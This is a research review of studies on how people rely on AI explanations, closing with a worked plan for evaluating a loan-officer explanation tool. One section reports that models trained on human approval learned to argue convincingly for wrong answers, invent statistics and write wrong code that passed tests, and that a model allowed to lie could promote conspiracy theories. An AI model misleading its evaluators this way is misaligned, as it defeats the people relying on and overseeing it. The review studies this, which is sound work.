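The paper reports no significance tests for these results. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The increase in acceptance of right answers, from about 60% to 75%, is better supported and counts in favour of traces.

One of the study's examples suggests why two-sided arguments might make people sceptical without helping them much. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was a list of mistakes that somebody might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, none of which R1 had made. A model can write a list like this about almost any answer, so people learn little from it about whether this answer is wrong. Bansal and colleagues' arguments for the second most likely answer also made people more sceptical but not significantly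 more accurate.

People's ratings were again unreliable. In 83% of cases, participants said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model wrote the argument, and it was given only the problem and the answer.

### What gave wrong explanations away

When participants in Si and colleagues' study correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in about 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

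Danry and colleagues also found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. An explanation is logically invalid if its conclusion does not follow from its premises. For true headlines, the researchers found no significant effect of validity.

People shown reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' study also seem to have found clues in them. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time, compared with 87% and 56% when they called the trace helpful. They may have taken a confusing trace as a sign that the model was struggling, which they would not get from a polished argument written afterwards.

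Others caught the error because they had something else to consult. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students question the bail model with a tool that could show, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample was very small, and the students had already said that race should not count, so they knew what to ask. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had the passages as well as the explanation usually relied on the passages when they rejected a wrong answer. But they were right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong, which was not significantly better than people who had the explanation alone.

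It is less clear what kind of person resists a wrong explanation. Cabitza and colleagues found that the best puzzle solvers suffered less from irrelevant explanations than the worst, but each group had only about five or six students. In Danry and colleagues' study, people who did well on a short test of careful thinking were not significantly more resistant. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic even believed the headline more after a deceptive explanation.

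Palod and colleagues checked knowledge more strictly by requiring anyone who claimed to know the answer to give it before seeing the AI's. With no explanation, these participants judged the AI correctly 80% of the time. None of the explanations raised that figure, although there were few such participants.

### Training a model on people's approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people tend to approve wrong answers that come with a convincing argument, this training will reward the model for arguing convincingly for wrong answers.

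For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models either to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, or to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew which answers and programs were right, so they could check these judgments.

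| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be right. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and one defended answer A at the start and answer B at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and one supported its wrong answer with invented statistics. Si and colleagues' participants had relied most on this kind of inconsistency as a clue, and training removed much of it. Training also made the wrong programs harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote for them. As a check, Wen and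 colleagues also trained models with a reward for being right. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and let a model easily earn a high reward without doing the task. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim. In a LessWrong post about this work, they say they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

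In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models, so a model can become more misleading when its reward is faulty. It is unclear whether standard training has this effect, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments.

People's ratings can also favour a misleading model. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could shift people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it had argued for the conspiracy, so training on those ratings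 would reward the model for promoting conspiracies. However, arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and the false arguments' effect on belief disappeared when the researchers later corrected them.

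## When people do examine an explanation

In these experiments, some people who saw a wrong explanation caught the error, while others who saw the same explanation did not. Researchers have two main accounts of why. One is that people avoid effortful thinking unless something pushes them into it. The other is that people weigh the effort, and examine an explanation when doing so is easy and a mistake would have consequences for them.

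### Mental shortcuts, or a choice about effort

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) favours the account based on mental shortcuts. That account comes from dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by fast, automatic thinking and only sometimes switch to slow, deliberate thinking. Because slow thinking is tiring, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is instead of judging each explanation on its content. An explanation can improve that impression just by being there. If so, better explanations won't help much until something interrupts people's habit of relying on that impression.

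Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that people are making a choice, though not always a conscious one. They point out that people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss. We can write their idea as an inequality, in which a person checks the advice if

chance that it is wrong × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > effort of checking

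Suppose someone earns 50 cents for each maze she gets right, with help from an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. We can measure her effort by what she would pay to avoid it. With invented figures for effort and for the chance of catching an error, the sums might be:

| Maze | Help | Expected gain from checking | Effort | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Advice only | .20 × 1.0 × 50 = 10 cents | 2 cents | Yes |
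| Easy | Advice and drawn path | .20 × 1.0 × 50 = 10 cents | 1 cent | Yes |
| Hard | Advice only | .20 × .80 × 50 = 8 cents | 15 cents | No |
| Hard | Advice and drawn path | .20 × .90 × 50 = 9 cents | 3 cents | Yes |

On the easy maze she checks anyway, so the explanation changes nothing. On the hard maze, following a drawn path is worth the effort, but checking without one isn't, because she would have to solve the whole maze. The gain in the last row is slightly too high, because after catching an error she still has to find the right exit. If that costs her 15 cents, she avoids a loss of 35 cents and her expected gain is 6.3 cents, which is still more than the cost of following the path.

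People have to guess these quantities, and they may guess badly. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) list biases that could distort the guesses. For example, someone who has used an AI for weeks may believe she already knows how it works and would learn nothing from an explanation. They also think people avoid information that would make them feel worse, a motive the inequality leaves out. A person planning her finances, for instance, might skip the part about risks. This is a position paper and presents no new data.

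The loss in the inequality is also the checker's own, so high stakes for a loan applicant may not make the officer check.

The two accounts are hard to test against each other because researchers can attribute almost any failure to check to effort afterwards. For instance, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't reduce overreliance in Bansal and colleagues' experiments because the reviews were too easy to need them and the arguments about the law school questions were too hard to follow. That may be right, but nobody had measured the effort. The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are better evidence, since they published most of their predictions before collecting the data.

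### Mazes with the answer drawn in

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

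The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward. Their estimates appear to be in log-odds, and the table converts them to odds ratios on that assumption. Each ratio is the odds of accepting wrong advice in the condition named first, divided by the odds in the other condition.

| Comparison | Odds of accepting wrong advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
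| No path or drawn path, easy maze | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No path or drawn path, medium maze | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No path or drawn path, hard maze | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written path or drawn path, medium maze | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written path or drawn path, hard maze | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents, hard maze | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

On hard mazes, someone who would have accepted half of the wrong advice without a drawn path would have accepted about 15% of it with one. This is strong evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance even when nothing forces people to think. The path had a larger effect when the researchers repeated the comparison with bonuses.

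The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the path would help on medium and hard mazes but not on easy ones. They found no clear effect on medium mazes and took the result for easy mazes as support for their prediction. But the interval for easy mazes is so wide that it includes effects larger than the estimate for hard ones. People also accepted wrong advice much less often on easy mazes, so there was less overreliance for the path to reduce.

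The written path listed the same moves in words ("left, up, right, up"), and people had to trace them on the maze themselves. It didn't reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. It didn't increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that people trust an AI more whenever it explains itself.

In a small follow-up, the part of the path beyond a wall was coloured blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted any wrong advice. Each had three chances, so the true rate could still be around 6%. The colour also amounts to a warning that the answer is wrong, and a system that could give such a warning could usually look for a better answer instead.

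In the last study, 76 people chose between doing a maze with an explanation and doing it for more pay without one. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path than for a written one, so people seem to value explanations that save them effort.

Before using mazes, the researchers started two studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They think the five paragraphs were too easy, because many participants skimmed for key words. This fits their account, but it also means the best evidence for it comes from a task they chose after another had shown no large effect.

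### Whether the explanation lets people check the answer

A path drawn through a maze is an unusual explanation because it settles whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. It compares the maze to mathematical problems that take very long to solve by any known method but whose solutions are quick to check.

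Suppose a judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, with feature weights such as +15 points for earlier arrests and +10 for being 22. She can confirm the defendant's age and record, but she still can't tell whether this defendant will reoffend. She couldn't tell even if the weights were perfectly faithful, because they describe only how the model reached its score. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness.

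Whether people can verify an answer depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence confirming this in a trusted source, that sentence is enough to verify the answer. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know what is in the rest of the review. Similarly, if the question is which of three exits from a maze is closest, a path to one of them doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, though people would have to trust that each path was the shortest.

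Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well when given only the AI's advice and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some cases are debatable. For example, they judged that the explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 food task did not allow verification, although those explanations often revealed the AI's mistakes.

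If nobody can catch an error by reading the explanation, ignoring it may be sensible, and the judge does better to rely on whichever is usually right about such cases, her own judgment or the model. Fok and Weld call this strategy-graded reliance, in contrast to the usual outcome-graded reliance. They imagine two loan applicants with identical details, for whom a model gives identical advice. One repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, although the loan officer could not have told them apart.

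Outcome grading can also hide large differences in performance. Suppose an AI names only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations always let people see whether it is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, and Blake, who is right 50% of the time, accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves:

Avery: .10 + .90 × .80 = .82

Blake: .10 + .90 × .50 = .55

Both rely on the AI almost perfectly when graded by outcome, but Blake makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Most experiments on overreliance grade by outcome, so their figures are better evidence of carelessness in a task like the maze, where people could have checked the AI's answer, than in one like predicting crime, where they could not.

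Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases with a model's advice, and the argument fails for other purposes. A developer who learns that a film-review model relies on the director's name has found a fault, even though the explanation doesn't verify the answer for any review. The explanation must be faithful here, because an unfaithful one could hide the fault. The refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change isn't trying to verify an answer either. In the Social Security experiment, the useful explanations helped people by giving them a rule for the next case rather than a way to check an answer.

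### Five seconds with an explanation

In most real tasks, people first have to decide whether to read the explanation at all. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025) had planned to compare kinds of explanation, but found that participants often barely looked at them. For each of 15 university students, the 283 participants predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 73% of the time. Most participants also saw which facts had influenced its suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data, a bar chart or text.

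In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation to choose a clearly wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed it. This is less bad than it sounds, because the instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the answer all of these participants had already given.

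Across all cases, people spent about half as long on the final answer when the AI agreed with them. The inequality may explain this. Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own. If their mistakes and the AI's were independent, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where it agreed with them and 41% of those where it didn't. People therefore had more reason to read the explanation when they disagreed with the AI. But they will then miss the errors they share with it. For example, a loan officer with the same bias as the bank's model would have no reason to examine its explanation.

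Reading for longer didn't make people more accurate. Their final answers were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than twenty, probably in part because they spent longer on cases they found difficult. With the AI's help, people's overall accuracy rose to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's accuracy alone.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. People spent the most time on written explanations, which also made them the most likely to switch. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the texts switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the texts persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Those with experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was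 wrong. Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns after seeing the data, and some of the groups are small.

### Making people think first

If people skip explanations out of habit, a designer can interrupt the habit. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and hospitals use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these functions with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was.

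Some participants saw all this immediately, with or without the AI's confidence. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they could see the AI's suggestion. The three forcing devices did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Finding the main source of carbohydrates | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
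| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, a fairly small effect of 0.36 standard deviations. It more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, an effect of 0.66 standard deviations, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing devices were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the others, which cancelled most of the gain from cases where the AI was wrong.

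We can't tell whether forcing made people read the explanations more carefully. Everyone who had the AI's help also got explanations, so people may have spent the 30 seconds looking at the meal instead. The result also fits both accounts of why people don't check. Waiting interrupts a habit, and it removes the time saved by accepting the advice at once. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the result in the second way.

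People trusted and liked the system least in the conditions where they did best when its advice was wrong. They also rated the forcing devices as more complex. The average differences in trust and liking were small, however, and significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited most from forcing, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the main source of carbohydrates from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gap was clearer for the full answer, which included the best replacement. That share rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to about 6% among the rest.

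Forcing people to answer first can also make them stubborn. In the study of university students, all of whom answered first, those who had spent longer on their own answer were significantly less likely to switch to the AI's.

Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. It found that partial explanations reduced overreliance. Fok and Weld had suggested that a maze with 90% of its path drawn might still be easy enough to check.

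### Displays that make reasoning easier to check

Designers can make advice easier to check instead of making it harder to accept. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some saw ordinary text. Others could step through the solution as text with coloured quantities, as simple program code, or as a graph linking each quantity to the ones used to calculate it. All the students judged whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

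| Display | Judged correctly | Wrong step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, but did not differ significantly from one another. The time differences between pairs of displays were not significant.

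Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The judgements therefore don't show whether students found errors or were merely suspicious. Finding the wrong step is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and guessing would seldom have worked. The experiment shows that the displays make checking easier, but because the students' whole task was to look for errors, it doesn't show whether people who just want an answer would bother to check.

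*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to an ordinary decision. The 204 participants answered a puzzle, saw a language model's reasoning and could then change their answer. One group saw the reasoning as text, and another saw the same content as a graph, with lines showing which statements supported or contradicted others. For five of the 15 puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

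On hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, people given graphs followed wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often than people given text, and corrected their answers 18 points more often. On easy verbal puzzles there was no detectable difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted this pattern for mazes, although here too the easy puzzles may have left little room for improvement.

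On visual puzzles, where people had to complete a pattern of shapes, the graphs made people about 17 points less likely to respond correctly to the reasoning, by accepting it when it was right or rejecting it when it was wrong. This was mainly because they rejected right reasoning more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph lets people trace a chain of logic, but that statements about shapes are hard to check without going back to the picture. Participants asked for highlights on the pictures. How easily people can check an explanation again seems to depend on how well it suits the task. But every participant saw the model's reasoning, so we don't know whether either format was better than no reasoning.

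People preferred the format they did worse with. They were more satisfied with text for verbal puzzles and with graphs for visual puzzles, where they also found graphs more helpful. But students in Zhou and colleagues' study did better with the interactive displays and also tended to rate them above plain text.

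## Designing an evaluation that an empty explanation would fail

Anyone who had relied on the satisfaction ratings in Wang and colleagues' study would have picked the worse format. A good evaluation should prevent such mistakes, and an explanation that tells people nothing should fail it.

Suppose a company offers the bank a tool for its loan officers, who already see the model's estimate of each applicant's risk. The tool shades the three facts that influenced the estimate most, and a language model adds a sentence about them, such as "The long repayment period raises the risk." The company reports that 90% of the officers who tried the tool found it helpful.

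### Deciding what the explanation should improve

"Helpful" could mean that the tool helps officers notice bad advice from the model, helps them tell applicants what to change, or helps developers find faults. Each needs a different test, so the bank should choose one before it sees any results. Suppose the bank chooses the first.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Jessica Hullman recommends writing the task as a decision problem. The officer can approve or refuse, and the right choice depends on whether the applicant will repay. Each outcome also needs a score. Suppose the bank gains £3,000 from a loan that is repaid and loses £7,000 on a default. Approving then makes money on average if the risk of default is below 30%, because at 30% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.70 × £3,000 = 0.30 × £7,000).

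The bank can now work out how much there is to gain before it recruits anyone. If 20% of applicants default, approving everyone earns

.80 × £3,000 − .20 × £7,000 = £1,000 per application

Suppose a perfectly rational officer could use the applications to pick out a quarter of the applicants with a 50% risk, leaving the rest with a 10% risk. Refusing the risky quarter earns

.75 × (.90 × £3,000 − .10 × £7,000) = £1,500 per application

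The information is therefore worth £500 per application. If the riskiest quarter of applicants had only a 28% risk, a rational officer would still approve everyone, and the information would be worth nothing. An experiment with those applicants would show no benefit from any explanation, however good.

The £500 is the value of the application, not of the shading. The tool calculates the shading from the application and the model's estimate, so an officer who already made perfect use of both would gain nothing from it. Real officers can gain from the tool because they may overlook the repayment period until it is shaded, but on average they can't earn more than the rational officer's £1,500.

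Hullman also suggests checking what officers already know. The bank would have them judge old applications without the tool, then calculate how much better a rational decision-maker would do with both the applications and the officers' judgements than with the judgements alone. If officers already refuse most of the risky quarter, the tool has little to add.

### Checking the tool without people

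Officers can't see whether the shading is faithful, so the bank should test this by computation first. In the best-known test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and made new heatmaps for the same pictures. A heatmap that reflects what the classifier has learned should change. In a second test, they trained classifiers on data with shuffled labels. These classifiers memorised their training examples but could only guess on new ones, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

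Grad-CAM passed, as did plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several groups of layers, the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones, but a heatmap of the scores without their signs still showed the outline of a bird. Anyone judging that heatmap by eye could have taken it for an explanation of a working classifier.

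Later work found that the test can fail good methods and pass useless ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that if a picture contains one object in the middle, a heatmap may highlight that object whether or not the classifier has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to name only one of them. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained classifier and both objects for a random one, so the method passed the test.

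In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because two random heatmaps never look alike. They also showed that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, so the lake remains unimportant. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but better on a test that blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use randomisation to rank methods.

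Researchers still use the randomisation test as a first check. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), randomising part of a bird classifier cut its accuracy from 92% to 1.5%, and the correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite for one method, whose heatmaps barely changed after the last three layers were randomised. Binder and colleagues' argument may explain some of that similarity, since the lower layers were intact. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends repeating the randomisation several times, in case two explanations are similar by chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still be useless for a particular task.

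The same idea works for other kinds of explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any finding about a network with the same analysis of a random one. Its title refers to a study in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people in a brain scanner. The study found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the features that researchers label. They kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values, and the features still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses.

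The bank can shuffle the records of who repaid, retrain its model on them and run the tool again. Suppose the shading changes completely, but most of the sentences still give long repayment periods and low incomes as the reasons. The language model is then producing the reasons lenders usually give, whatever the tool has shaded. The bank replaces the language model with a template that names the shaded facts. Random shading would also have passed this test, so the bank should then change the shaded facts to other realistic values and check that this moves the estimate more than changing unshaded facts does.

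### Choosing the comparison groups

The tool is now ready to test on officers, who all see the same applications and estimates. One group sees nothing else. A second sees a placebic explanation, "The model based this estimate on the applicant's details." A third sees scrambled explanations, which the tool produced for other applicants with similar estimates. The last sees the tool's real explanations.

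| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Real and none | The whole effect of switching the tool on |
| Placebic and none | The effect of having something that looks like a reason |
| Real and placebic | The effect of the tool's content, and of having shading to look at |
| Real and scrambled | The effect of content that fits the application |

A scrambled explanation can do harm, so people might do better with the real one even if it doesn't help them. Including a group that gets no explanation guards against mistaking this difference for a benefit. Kaur and colleagues' survey with rearranged charts had no such group.

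An experiment by Lai and Tan shows why the no-explanation group isn't enough. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* summarises the results. People who saw a random heatmap with the AI's answer accepted the answer more often and were more accurate than people who saw the answer alone. Real heatmaps did better still. Without the random heatmaps, the researchers would have credited the whole gain to the content of the real ones.

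Many researchers compare their method with a baseline that is much easier to beat. Suh and colleagues found papers that compared a new method with a clearly worse explanation, for instance one with grammatical errors or logical flaws. A placebic explanation should be as well written as the real one and appear on the screen in the same way.

### Including enough bad advice

If the model is nearly always right, anything that makes officers agree with it will raise their accuracy, even an empty explanation. The bank therefore needs enough cases where the model's advice was wrong. It should use loans it granted before it had the model, because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It should also use the model's real mistakes, because errors that researchers plant may be easier to spot.

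Suppose officers without the tool accept 60% of wrong advice, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% at the usual 5% level. If all judgements were independent, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (.60 × .40 + .50 × .50) / .10² = about 385 judgements of wrong advice

But an officer who accepts one piece of wrong advice is more likely to accept the next. If judgements by the same officer have a correlation of .1, the bank has to multiply the total by 1 + .1 × (m − 1), where m is the number of wrong cases each officer sees. It needs 97 officers per group if each sees 6 wrong cases, or 68 if each sees 12.

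If the model is wrong 20% of the time, an officer would have to review 60 applications to see 12 errors, which might take several hours. The bank could save time by including a larger share of errors, but officers might then learn to distrust the model more than they should. If the bank does this, it should report how often officers accept right and wrong advice separately, and weight the two rates by how often the model is right and wrong in practice.

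### Comparing officers with an ideal decision-maker

The evaluation should mainly measure how well officers decide, in money or in correct decisions. Ratings are also useful, because officers may switch off a tool they dislike. But ratings alone are poor evidence, especially when the whole evaluation is a question like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which Suh and colleagues describe as typical of many papers.

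Even a measured improvement is hard to interpret unless the bank knows how much improvement was possible. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's for each case. People therefore have to answer once before they see any advice.

Suppose officers and the model agree on 65 of 100 applications and are right on 55 of them. On the other 35, the model is right 20 times and the officers 15 times. Officers alone would get 70 right and the model alone 75. The baseline is the higher of these scores, 75.

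Suppose also that 20 of the disagreements are about salaried applicants, where the model is right 17 times, and 15 are about self-employed applicants, where the officers are right 12 times. A rational decision-maker would follow the model for salaried applicants and the officers for self-employed ones, and get 55 + 17 + 12 = 84 right. The most anyone could expect to gain over the baseline is 9 correct decisions.

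With the tool, officers follow the model in 25 of the 35 disagreements and get 78 applications right. The rational decision-maker would follow it in only 20. If it had to follow the model 25 times, it would choose all 20 salaried applicants and 5 of the self-employed, and get 81 right on average. Guo and colleagues use this figure to divide the officers' shortfall in two:

Reliance loss = (84 − 81) / 9 = 1/3

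Discrimination loss = (81 − 78) / 9 = 1/3

Officers lose a third of the possible gain by following the model too often, and another third by following it in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). The bank can calculate both losses for every group. A placebic explanation is the same for every application, so it might change how often officers follow the model, but it shouldn't help them choose when to follow it, unless it prompts them to look harder. If the content of the tool's explanations is useful, officers who see it should have a lower discrimination loss than those who see placebic or scrambled explanations.

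When Guo and colleagues applied their method to the hotel reviews, the rational decision-maker did hardly better than the AI alone, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance. They also reanalysed the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People followed the AI more often than they should have, but nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making them more cautious would not have helped much.

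These figures probably overstate the discrimination loss. Each review or question has its own text, and Guo and colleagues treated every text as a separate signal, so their rational decision-maker in effect knew who was right about each one. In the loan example, this would raise the ideal score from 84 to 90, which no officer could reach by reading the applications. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

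### Showing that two groups are equal

Suppose officers' ratings of the tool and the placebic explanation don't differ significantly. The bank would still need an equivalence test, like those in the Social Security experiment, to show that the ratings are about equal.

It first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. It then runs two tests, one to rule out that the tool's average rating is lower by 0.5 or more and one to rule out that it is higher by 0.5 or more. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. If the true difference is zero, the number of people needed in each group is

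n = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from wanting an 80% chance that both tests succeed, which leaves a 10% chance of failure for each. With a standard deviation of 1.3,

n = 2 × 1.69 × 8.57 / 0.25 = about 116

A margin of 0.25 would require four times as many people. If the tool's true rating were 0.2 points higher, the bank would need about twice as many people to show that the difference was below 0.5.

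Few studies are this large. The chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues had less than a third as many people in each group. With a standard deviation of 1.3, the 90% interval would extend 0.52 points on either side of the observed difference, so the experiment could not have shown equality within half a point even if the two averages had been identical.

If the bank does show that the ratings are equal, it has learned that its questionnaire can't be used to distinguish the tool from an empty explanation. The tool may still be useful, but the evidence for that will have to come from the decisions.

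### Cost, and who takes part

With four groups of 116, the experiment needs 464 people. If they are lay participants paid £10 an hour for half an hour each, they would cost £2,320, which most research groups could afford. A bank may not have 464 loan officers, though, and can't easily spare the ones it has. It can run the computed checks first, since a tool that fails them needs no experiment. If only a few officers are available, each can use every version of the tool, with different applications for each version and an order that varies between officers.

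Suh and colleagues found that only 0.7% of papers tested their method on people. In reply to doubts about their search, they note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%. Cost can't be the only reason that tests are rare. Of 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts used terms suggesting human evaluation, 109 had not tested their method on anybody. Some researchers considered their method explainable by design, and others had only compared its output with human labels. Of the 128 papers that did report a test on people, 13 didn't say how many took part.

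Many of the tests also used students instead of the pilots, doctors or security experts the system was meant for, while others used only two or three experts. Early tests can use lay people in place of experts. If lay people do no better with the tool than with a placebic explanation on a task they understand, the bank has reason to doubt the tool. But success with lay people doesn't show that officers will benefit, because officers may already know what the tool tells them.

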